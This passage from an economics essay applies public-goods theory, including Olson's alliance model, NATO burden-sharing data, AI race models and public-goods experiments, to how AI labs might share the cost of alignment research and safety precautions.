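| 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 | Largest, 8 | 8 | 40% | 5 |

Inequality between labs raises total funding, but moderate inequality raises it only slightly. Because of neutrality, the total doesn't rise until some lab falls below the threshold.

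Concentration also makes funding depend on one lab's decisions. If the 40-unit lab refused to give, the 25-unit lab would fund 5 units in its place, but the total would fall by more than a third, compared with about 1% if one of five equal labs refused. In the model, the 25-unit lab can replace the leader's research at once, though in practice it would first have to build a research program.

When the richest lab pays for all the research, it is still better off than the labs that pay nothing. It has 32 units left for its products, while the second-largest lab has 25, and both can use the same research. Faias and colleagues show that contributors always do better than non-contributors when preferences are identical. But size is much less of an advantage than it would be if every lab paid in proportion to its size. In the middle row, the largest lab starts with 4 units more than the third-largest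 but ends up with only 0.4 more to spend on other things.

### Why the contributing share shrinks

In Andreoni's 1988 result, the contributing share tends to zero as the population grows, because almost everyone in a large population is below the threshold. Additional members can increase the total, which raises the threshold, and they also fill the gaps near the top of the ranking, so a smaller fraction of the population can supply the good.

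If the labs' resources are evenly spaced between 16 and 24 units, two labs contribute when there are five, three when there are ten, 12 when there are 100, and 38 when there are 1,000. The share that contributes falls from 40% to less than 4%, although the number of contributors keeps rising. Cornes and Hartley likewise note that in a large economy, a vanishing fraction of people can still be a large number.

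Andreoni's result has little bearing on a group of five or ten labs, because at least one of them always contributes, and differences in resources between the largest labs matter more than the number of labs. If ten labs have equal resources, all of them contribute, but if one has over 25% more than the next largest, only that one does.

Later work has added some of the motives that Andreoni thought the model left out. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* extends the two-step method to donors who also get a private benefit from giving. Some of these donors have no dropout value, because they would keep giving however much others provided. A lab that publishes alignment research partly to attract staff could be one of them, though it might give only a little.

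Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, studied people who give partly to make up for harm they cause, as when a traveler pays to offset the emissions from a flight. When people have this motive, average giving doesn't fall to zero as the economy grows. Some labs may see alignment research as compensation for the risk their own models add. If labs far smaller than the leader fund shared research, a motive like this could explain it, though those labs might also care more about alignment.

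### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the theory to military alliances. They wanted to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO when its European allies were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves alone.

Two imagined allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, can buy defense at the same price, but Big Atlantis values each unit more. If neither country's wealth affects how much defense it wants, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would alone, and Little Atlantis buys nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

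Income effects make the result less extreme but don't remove it. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis, with the same income per person and the same tastes, and pays twice as much toward their shared defense. The same total protects both countries, but one more unit protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so it is worth twice as much there. Since a unit costs both countries the same, either Big Atlantis wants to buy more or Little Atlantis wants to buy less, and Big Atlantis ends up paying more than two thirds of the total.

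The same comparison of costs and benefits applies to the labs. In the example with a 40-unit leader, that lab gets about 35% of the value of the last unit of research but pays the whole cost.

Olson's doubt about threats from a group's largest member applies to alliances too. Olson and Zeckhauser added that even a successful threat would win only a small contribution from a small ally. They suggested that the smaller NATO members could form a union, which they thought would help the United States too. A merger of small labs would likewise help the largest lab. If the labs with 15, 12 and 8 units merged, the new 35-unit lab would contribute 1.67 units. The 40-unit lab would cut its contribution from 8 to 6.67, and the total would rise to 8.33.

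They allowed one exception, for countries desperate for security, which may not spend any less when an ally helps them. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces joined the Allied side. A lab that came to see misalignment as an immediate threat to its survival might likewise keep funding alignment research even if its rivals were funding it too.

### What NATO members spent

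Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members. They predicted that countries with larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defense. The figures for 1964 include these countries:

| Country | National product, billions of dollars | Defense budget, % of national product |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 89 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 7.0 |
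| Italy | 44 | 4.1 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation between size and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant, and differences in income per person didn't explain it. It was stronger in the 1960 data, at 0.64.

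However, the 1964 result depends heavily on the countries at the two ends of the table. The correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States, and to 0.19 without Luxembourg as well. Leaving out Portugal instead raises the correlation for the remaining 13 countries to 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser treated as a national goal separate from NATO's. With so few countries, one or two unusual cases can make the theory look much better or much worse.

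The data fit a disproportionate burden better than a threshold below which countries pay nothing. All 13 of the other countries in the test had defense budgets, although with identical preferences and *a* = 0.2, the United States would have paid for everything, because its economy was more than six times the size of any ally's. (Olson and Zeckhauser left out Iceland, which had no armed forces.) Armies also serve purely national purposes, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected this to keep smaller countries' spending up. They argued that a less united alliance might have larger forces, because allies that distrust each other have private reasons to arm. They also thought a small country could get a fair amount of conventional defense from the first few percent of its income, before costs began to rise.

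A small AI lab needs some safety research for its own products, and its first experiments may be cheap. Some labs below the threshold may therefore publish safety research.

A comparison within NATO is more persuasive. Members divided the cost of shared facilities, such as pipelines and supply depots, by agreed percentages, so no country paid the full price of an additional unit. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger percentage of their income, with a correlation of −0.54. American generosity or irresponsible allies can't easily explain why the same countries behaved differently under different payment rules. But the facilities were all in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, which gave the Europeans another reason to pay.

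The theory also fit data from outside NATO reasonably well. Among 97 UN members, larger economies came closer to paying their assigned contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed a strong relationship between size and the percentage of income given. In another set, the relationship fell just short of statistical significance.

Later studies of NATO don't find a steady relationship between the size of a member's economy and its defense burden. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found no support for the claim that the size of a member's economy determines the percentage it spends on defense. They also found that selective incentives tend to make small allies free ride less. *European NATO Burden Sharing*, a master's thesis by van Dam (2025), examined spending by the alliance's European members from 1960 to 2024 and found no stable long-run link between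 a country's share of GDP and its share of the defense burden.

The United States still spends far more per person than NATO's European members, $2,244 in 2024 compared with an average of $593, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS. This doesn't test the theory, because Americans are richer on average and their armed forces do much besides defending Europe. NATO members have since agreed to a common spending target of 3.5% of GDP by 2035. If they meet it, their percentages will reflect the agreement more than what each country would have chosen alone.

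The NATO evidence gives moderate support to the claim that the largest member pays more than its share, but little support to a fixed relationship between size and effort. Labs also differ from allies in that a lab can gain customers if a rival fails, while countries in an alliance usually want their partners to survive.

### When the richest lab isn't the one that pays

Olson and Zeckhauser called a country "larger" if it put a higher absolute value on defense, whatever the reason. They expected a country that was more worried about the enemy than its ally was to pay a larger share of the costs than it received of the benefits, even if both had the same income. Turkey may be an example. It bordered the Soviet Union and spent a larger percentage of its income on defense than Germany did, although Germany's income per person was about seven times as high. AI labs can differ in resources, stakes,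 concern or research costs, and each difference can make a different lab the one that pays.

When budgets are limited and labs are otherwise alike, their resources determine which of them pay. If labs can raise as much capital as they want at a constant cost, the lab with the largest stake pays instead, even if it is one of the poorest. In the earlier example with stakes of 50%, 30% and 20%, the lab that paid for everything had a smaller net gain than the middle lab, which never happens when labs differ only in resources.

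A company that earns most of its money outside AI might have the largest budget but a smaller stake than a specialized lab with more AI customers. The diversified company would then pay under the budget model, and the specialized lab would pay under Olson's model.

Concern for alignment and the cost of research can also outweigh size. If a unit of research costs lab *i* an amount *k*ᵢ, its dropout value is

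(*w*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ) × *a*ᵢ/(1 − *a*ᵢ)

The lab with the highest value always contributes, so a smaller lab can move up the ranking by caring more about alignment or by doing the research more cheaply. The next table again uses the labs with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units and changes only the second-largest.

| The 25-unit lab | Largest lab gives | 25-unit lab gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is like the others | 8 | 0 | 8 |
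| Wants a third of its full income to go to alignment | 2.86 | 6.43 | 9.29 |
| Wants 40% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wants 20% but does research at half the cost | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At 40%, the second-largest lab funds all the alignment research. It has 15 units left for its products, while the leader keeps all 40 of its own. The smallest lab couldn't end the leader's contributions just by caring more, because the leader stops giving only when others provide 10 units, and the smallest lab has 8.

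When the 25-unit lab's costs halve, it produces the same 10 units of research for 5 units of resources. By its own preferences, it is still worse off than when the leader paid for the research and this lab could spend all 25 units on other things. Relatedly, Cornes and Hartley prove that of two contributors with the same preferences, the one with the higher research costs is better off.

In examples with two contributors that have equal budgets, a contributor that can do the work at half the other's cost pays for everything. In examples with four contributors that have equal budgets, one whose costs are a third higher than the others' gives nothing.

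Olson and Zeckhauser thought that cost differences between countries mattered little compared with differences in how much they valued defense. Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, lists four assumptions behind their model: allies are equally efficient at providing defense, defense is a pure public good, allies decide without consulting each other, and an alliance produces only one public good. According to Boyer, researchers had paid much more attention to the assumption that defense is a pure public good than to the other three.

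Equal efficiency is a doubtful assumption for alignment research, since labs differ in experience and in access to frontier models. It is also doubtful that alignment research is a single public good. If labs have different strengths, one might pay for most of the interpretability research while a rival pays for most of the evaluations. Each would then free ride on the other's work, so a lab's contribution to one field would be a poor guide to whether it was giving less than its share overall.

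## What changes when safety depends on each lab's own conduct and the labs are racing?

In the models so far, each lab's research adds to one stock that every lab can use. Precautions against harm don't add up in this way. If nine labs protect their AI systems from theft and a tenth doesn't, thieves will go to the tenth, and a stolen system could harm everyone. Labs also spend much of the rest of their money trying to build more capable systems before their competitors do, whereas the models assume that this spending takes nothing from rivals and puts nobody at risk.

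### When the weakest or the best effort counts

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared ordinary public goods, where contributions add up, with the weakest-link and best-shot goods from the first section. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this comparison to computer security and illustrated the three cases with a walled city:

- **Total effort:** The strength of the city's one wall depends on the sum of the builders' efforts.
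- **Weakest link:** The wall is uneven, and the city is only as safe as its lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Varian leaves out income effects, so in the total-effort case, as in Olson's model, the builder with the most to gain relative to the cost of effort does all the work. Only one builder contributes in the best-shot case too.

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful builder, so each one matches the others, up to the level it would choose for itself. The builder with the least to gain relative to cost therefore sets the highest level the group can sustain. Any lower level that they all share is also an equilibrium. Hirshleifer expected groups to settle on the highest level because everyone prefers it. Varian shows that this level is the only equilibrium if the builders act in turn.

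The free-rider problem can disappear in the weakest-link case. In the first section's example, where another unit of research is worth 2 − *G*/100 to each lab, the labs fund 100 units, less than the efficient total. Now suppose the same formula gives the value of care, and the least careful lab determines the level of protection for all of them. One more unit of protection then requires one more unit of care from every lab. Each lab pays for one unit and benefits from one unit, so they all stop at 100, which is also the efficient level. Varian proves that this holds for any number of identical players.

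Labs aren't identical, though, and a larger group is likely to include both more careful and less careful members. Suppose the level that each lab would choose for itself is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150. With total effort, the highest of these levels determines the outcome, and with a weakest link, the lowest does. On average they are:

| Labs | Shared research (highest level) | Weakest-link care (lowest level) |
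|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117 | 83 |
| 5 | 133 | 67 |
| 10 | 141 | 59 |

Varian draws the same conclusion more generally. Adding players makes a system more reliable if it depends on total effort, but less reliable if it depends on its weakest link. Another developer could therefore increase the supply of alignment research and still make the industry less safe.

Concentrating resources raises the supply of shared research but lowers the standard of weakest-link care. In the example, the five labs have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of resources, and each wants a fifth of its full income to go to safety. The largest lab funds 8 units of shared research, compared with a total of 4.76 if all five labs had equal resources. The smallest lab wants only 1.6 units of care, so no other lab has a reason to take more. With equal resources, each lab would take 4 units of care. Neutrality also fails for care,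 because a transfer to the poorest lab raises the standard.

### Which kind of safety work is which

A training method that any lab can copy fits the total-effort case, or the best-shot case if one good method makes the others unnecessary. Protecting models from theft, testing them before release and monitoring them afterward are closer to the weakest-link case, but only if one lab's failure would hurt the others. Many failures wouldn't hurt other labs. For example, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice mostly damages the company that runs it.

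The pure weakest-link case is too strict even for catastrophes, because it means that a careful lab achieves nothing as long as one rival is careless. The main version of the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives each lab its own independent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the labs' individual chances of avoiding one. If each lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 4.9% with five labs and 9.6% with ten. More care by any one lab always lowers the total risk, but each additional lab is another possible source of disaster.

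Shared research and individual care also affect each other. A published method can make care cheaper at every lab, including the one that values safety least. In the weakest-link case, a method makes the group safer only if it is cheap enough for the least careful lab to adopt.

### A choice between speed and safety

Care is harder to sustain when it slows a lab down. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online explanation of how to model AI governance, gives an example with two labs. Each can take a risky action that triples its own payoff but adds a one-half chance that both labs get nothing. One lab's expected payoffs are:

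| | Rival is safe | Rival takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lab takes the risk | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Whatever its rival does, a lab's expected payoff is 50% higher if it takes the risk. Both labs therefore take it, and each expects 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get if neither did. The same reasoning applies to any number of labs, but the outcome gets worse as the number grows. If five labs all take the risk, each expects about 0.09.

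Work on the number of competitors usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's "enmity" *e* measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

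Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. If *e* is only 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, but five still run a 60% risk. More teams are more dangerous here because each one is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it does.

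Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams lowers the risk. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners. If capability also matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, their formula gives a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. With μ = 1 and the same *e*, the risk rises from 56% to 72%.

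In this model, the teams have nothing to share and only the winner's precautions matter. The model therefore describes how carefully labs treat their own systems, but not how much alignment research they would publish.

### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

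In the budget model, dividing a fixed pool of money among more labs also reduces alignment funding, because each lab has less money and counts on the others' research. When labs are racing, they cut back instead because a lab that moves resources to safety falls behind.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, the firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for doom. Above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and they race anyway. As Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. That is a stronger claim than free riding. A free rider is at least glad that the good exists, whereas these firms would all prefer that nobody reached the finish line. (Risk can also have the opposite effect. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and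 Koh, as Gan summarizes it, high enough risk rules out racing.)

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the same cutoff the industry is on. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. In the budget model, by contrast, richer contributors always fund more alignment research.

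### How many labs before they stop slowing down?

Gan calculates how the pressure to race changes with each additional lab. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which usually makes that level less dangerous.

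Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A lab accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures the loss from waiting. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would accept another month of delay whenever *V* was at least *r*.

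The two terms in the condition reflect two separate problems. In the main version of the model, each lab accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so it ignores most of the danger its own speed creates. Each lab also has *N* − 1 rivals, and a head start could take the prize from any of them. Adding a lab makes both problems worse. It also slightly lowers the prize's share π, but not enough to offset them.

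| | Required reduction in hazard, per month | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The jump from 11% to 95% shows that a model of this kind can be very sensitive to the number of labs, but it doesn't show that the real industry is. Gan chooses κ so that three labs spend the assumed 50% of their compute on capability research. If a head start were half as valuable, they would spend only 8%, and if it were twice as valuable, 95%. The 75% probability of catastrophe is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

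The model fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so capability research can't exceed 95%. The labs' payoff also excludes revenue from customers, so four labs stop serving customers altogether. If a lab could choose its safety spending in this model, it would move the compute it uses to serve customers into safety, because it would lose nothing by doing so. The results therefore concern speed and can't show whether a fourth lab would raise or lower spending on alignment.

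The number of labs matters less if each lab's hazard is fixed. In the main version, a fourth lab makes each of the other three responsible for a smaller share of an unchanged hazard. In practice, a new lab would train new models that could fail in their own ways. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab keeps the hazard it had when there were three. The condition becomes

*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

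With Gan's figures, the required reduction is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab is now slightly more cautious with five labs than with three, because the prize is a smaller part of what they all have at stake. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong. This version seems to describe conduct better, and in it an additional lab can make the industry more dangerous without making any existing lab more reckless.

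Gan's results also suggest that labs would respond to better alignment research by racing faster, which would cancel part of the safety gain. If safety research were 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because development would be safer, the three labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the probability would fall only to 66%. Across the cases Gan reports, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. Audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 might encourage higher safety spending, which has a similar side effect. In the contribution models, by contrast, shared research keeps its full value once a lab has published it.

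If every lab immediately published its capability findings, the contest would disappear because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would move all the labs forward, so each would take account of the full hazard. Gan shows that they would then slow down to the pace of the common rule, however many labs there were. Publishing only alignment research doesn't have this effect, since labs can still compete on capabilities. Labs also publish late and keep some work private, so real releases would fall short of the ideal.

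### When competition makes labs more careful

A year before co-writing *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with two other economists, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of labs in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in a contest for a prize. If any player's technology crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the most reckless player determines the risk for all.

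A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore choose the same level of safety, and the player that most wants to win limits how high that level can be. Two players are more reckless than one would be, but if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, adding a third or fourth makes them more careful. This is because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others die with it, while being slightly more reckless is less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals.

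In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and avoiding catastrophe is worth ten times as much as the prize. With a moderately decisive contest (α = 3 in Polborn's notation), the lowest risk that the players can sustain is 6.7% with two players, 4.7% with five and 3.4% with ten. (Polborn's own formula gives 4.5% and 2.6% for the larger groups, but it only checks that nobody would gain by becoming slightly more reckless. A player in a large group may gain by becoming much more reckless.)

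The decline in risk assumes the newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing players. If one of the five valued the prize twice as much as the others, the risk would be 8.8%, higher than with two ordinary players. Varian's point about weakest links applies here too, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares less about safety.

Competition for customers can also encourage care. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, firms that build products on the same language model invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. Because the firm's gain comes partly at its rivals' expense, the firms would jointly prefer to invest less.

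Having more firms doesn't necessarily make products safer, because each firm has fewer sales to protect and so may invest less in safety. Suppose that the products are moderate substitutes (γ = 0.5), accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety data (β = 1), and the model's supplier does no extra safety training. Tsoy's formulas then imply that firms invest 15% more than the industry's optimum when there are two of them, 53% more when there are five, and twice the optimum when there are ten. But each firm's investment falls by about a third as the number of firms goes from two to ten.

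The supplier's own investment is more like a voluntary contribution, because every firm can use it. It rises with the number of firms because the supplier can charge each of them for access. But the supplier may still invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, so it mainly supports the view that competition encourages labs to fix faults their customers notice. Of all safety work, fixing those faults least needs voluntary contributions.

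A lab may also delay a release to learn from its rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it privately first. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar technology, each learns from the other's release, but the first to deploy gets a larger market share.

The outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the chance is low, both firms may deploy sooner than would maximize their joint profit. When it is higher, too few deploy, because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe. When it is higher still, neither deploys, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated. A rush to deploy is more likely when the firms' technology is similar. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm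 that waits is more likely to face an established rival.

Experience from deployment is thus itself a public good, and the middle outcome is ordinary free riding. But "too few" means too few to maximize the firms' joint profit, so the free riding may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither firm to deploy at first. Their model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how a third would change the outcome.

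### Adding rivalry to the budget model

These models don't let labs choose how much to contribute to a shared stock of alignment research while they compete on products. A small change to the budget model does. So far, a lab's utility has been *x*ᵢ^0.8 × *G*^0.2, where *x*ᵢ is its spending on everything except alignment. Suppose that this spending matters only as a share of all the labs' product spending, *X*, because it determines how the labs divide a fixed number of customers. Utility becomes

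(*x*ᵢ/*X*)^0.8 × *G*^0.2

With *n* equal labs of *w* units each, total alignment funding is then *nw*/(4*n* − 3) instead of *nw*/(4*n* + 1). In the table, each lab again has 20 units under entry, and the labs share 100 units under division.

| Labs | Entry, no rivalry | Entry, full rivalry | Division, no rivalry | Division, full rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.44 | 8.00 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 4.76 | 5.88 | 4.76 | 5.88 |
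| 10 | 4.88 | 5.41 | 2.44 | 2.70 |

The two versions of the model value products differently, so the direction of change matters more than the levels. Entry with new resources raised total alignment funding slightly in the earlier version, but lowers it under full rivalry. When one of two labs spends 1% more on products, its market share rises by about 0.5%, because its own spending is half of the total. When one of ten labs does so, its share rises by 0.9%. Each additional lab therefore makes product spending more rewarding and draws money away from alignment.

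The proof that a new lab can't lower the total amount of alignment research assumed that a lab with less research to use would also settle for less of everything else. This assumption no longer holds when the new lab makes product spending more worthwhile.

Partial rivalry can be enough to reverse the result. If a lab's payoff from products is *x*ᵢ/*X*^ρ, then ρ = 0 gives the original model and ρ = 1 gives full rivalry. Another lab's entry lowers total funding whenever ρ is above *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.2 and only about 0.02 when *a* is 0.02. Frontier labs compete for many of the same customers, so of the contribution models' conclusions, the claim that another well-funded lab can't reduce alignment funding is the least safe to apply to them.

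Olson's claim about the shortfall becomes stronger. If product spending only moves customers from one lab to another, the labs as a group gain nothing from it and would jointly prefer to put all their resources into alignment. This efficient level counts only the labs' interests and leaves out customers, who benefit from better products. Funding falls from 20% of the efficient level with two labs to 6% with five and 3% with ten. Dividing a fixed pool among more labs still reduces funding sharply, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way.

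Neutrality also holds. Two fully rivalrous labs with 50 units each give 10 units apiece to research. If 5 units move from one lab to the other, the recipient gives 15 and the other lab gives 5, so the total is still 20. Each contributor's preferred product spending depends on total research spending and total product spending, and a small transfer changes neither.

The largest lab still tends to fund the research. When five labs have resources of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units and are fully rivalrous, the largest funds all 10.8 units of research and the others fund none. This total is again higher than the 5.88 units that five equal labs would fund.

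Race models give a separate reason to prefer a clear leader. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to full safety, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. Jensen and colleagues similarly find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because that lab can be both far ahead and careful. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a lab somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

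Having a clear leader doesn't help ensure care in the weakest-link case, where a small lab with little to spend can undo every other lab's precautions. Even if the contribution models are right that the largest lab will pay for most of the shared research, the industry's safety would still depend on whether the smallest and least careful labs use it.

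## Do people and organisations give less in larger groups?

Experimenters have tested Olson's claim about group size mostly on students, who divide small sums between themselves and a group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave each player 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token given to the group earned every member a fraction of a cent, including members who gave nothing.

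### The return on a token

Economists call this fraction the marginal per-capita return. If it is 0.75, a one-cent token given in a group of four earns each member 0.75 cents and the group 3 cents. The giver loses a quarter of a cent, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing, even though the group earns most if everyone gives all their tokens.

If the group grows to ten and the return stays at 0.75, the newcomers take nothing from the others and a token earns the group 7.5 cents, as in Olson's inclusive groups. If ten people instead have to divide the original 3 cents, the return falls to 0.3, as in an exclusive group. Giving might then fall just because each player gets less from a token. Holding the return fixed isolates the effect of group size, but it also removes the shrinking stakes that made funding fall in Olson's arithmetic.

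Standard theory predicts that self-interested players will give nothing in any of these games, whether the group has four members or 100, as long as the return is below 1 and everyone knows which round is the last. So when people do give, it is for some reason outside the theory, such as concern for the others, hope of influencing them or confusion about the rules.

### Groups of four to 100

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) separately varied group size (four or ten) and each player's return on a token given to the group (0.3 or 0.75). When the same total gain was split among ten players instead of four, the return fell from 0.75 to 0.3 and average giving fell from 50% of tokens to 29%. When the return stayed the same, they found no significant effect of group size.

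Ten people may be too few to behave like one of Olson's large groups. The 1994 experiments therefore used groups of up to 100, with 1,908 students in all. Paying so many people in cash would have been expensive, so most of them earned up to three extra points on their course grade instead. They entered their decisions by computer over several weeks, and anyone who missed a round gave nothing by default.

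In *Cooperation in small groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) recalculated the averages from these earlier experiments and ran their own with 364 students, who played for cash in groups of two to eight. The table shows the average share of tokens that players gave over all rounds.

| Study and return | 2 players | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker, 0.3 | – | – | 13% | – | 29% | – | – |
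| Isaac and colleagues, 0.3 | – | – | 18% | – | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues, 0.3 | – | – | 11% | 23% | – | – | – |
| Isaac and Walker, 0.75 | – | – | 50% | – | 46% | – | – |
| Isaac and colleagues, 0.75 | – | – | 43% | – | 44% | 39% | 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues, 0.75 | 72% | 55% | 65% | 49% | – | – | – |

With a return of 0.3, people gave more in larger groups, at least up to 40 people. With a return of 0.75, group size made little difference in the two older studies, but Nosenzo and colleagues found less giving in larger groups. They also cite Jennifer Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 experiments, which found that people gave more in larger groups, though the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

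Some of the apparent effect of size in the 1994 results could come from the default rule, which applied to students who stopped logging in. In the later rounds, 35–45% of the members of 100-person groups entered no decision, compared with up to 60% in groups of four with the low return. But Isaac and colleagues also ran three 40-person experiments for cash, each in a single session, and these players gave even more than the 44% in the table. Isaac and Walker's groups of four, who also played for cash, had given 13%.

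People may give more in a larger group because they care what their gift does for others. With a return of 0.3, giving a token costs the giver 0.7 cents in a group of any size, but it earns the other members a total of 0.9 cents in a group of four and 29.7 cents in a group of 100. Isaac and colleagues suggested that players might also give in the hope that others will follow. At this return, a player who gives one token breaks even if the others give 2.3 tokens in total in response, which is 0.78 tokens each in a group of four but only 0.02 each in a group of 100. Neither explanation fits all the results, because raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 made no difference to giving in groups of 40 or 100.

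### Two to eight players

The groups that Nosenzo and colleagues studied are the closest in size to the number of AI labs. With the high return, players in groups of every size began by giving 71% to 77% of their tokens. Pairs kept this up until the last round, but giving declined in the larger groups, and fastest in groups of eight. However, groups of three gave less than groups of four. That difference could easily be chance, as there were only 10 to 20 groups of each size.

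In this setting, two of Olson's three claims held. Members of larger groups gave less, and larger groups fell further short of the efficient outcome, which was to give everything. But the total rose, from about 29 tokens a round for a pair to 78 for a group of eight. With the low return, all three claims failed, because members of groups of eight each gave about twice as much as members of groups of four.

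One explanation for the faster decline is Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt's "bad apple" hypothesis. Many people give only as long as others do, so one persistent free rider can end cooperation in the whole group. If a fifth of all people never cooperate, the chance of including at least one of them is 36% for a pair, 67% for a group of five and 89% for a group of ten. People in small groups may also be more afraid of setting off such a decline, a fear Olson expected in intermediate groups.

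Allowing players to punish free riders can change the effect of group size. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) compared groups of four with groups of 40 at the same return and found that punishment raised efficiency more in the larger groups.

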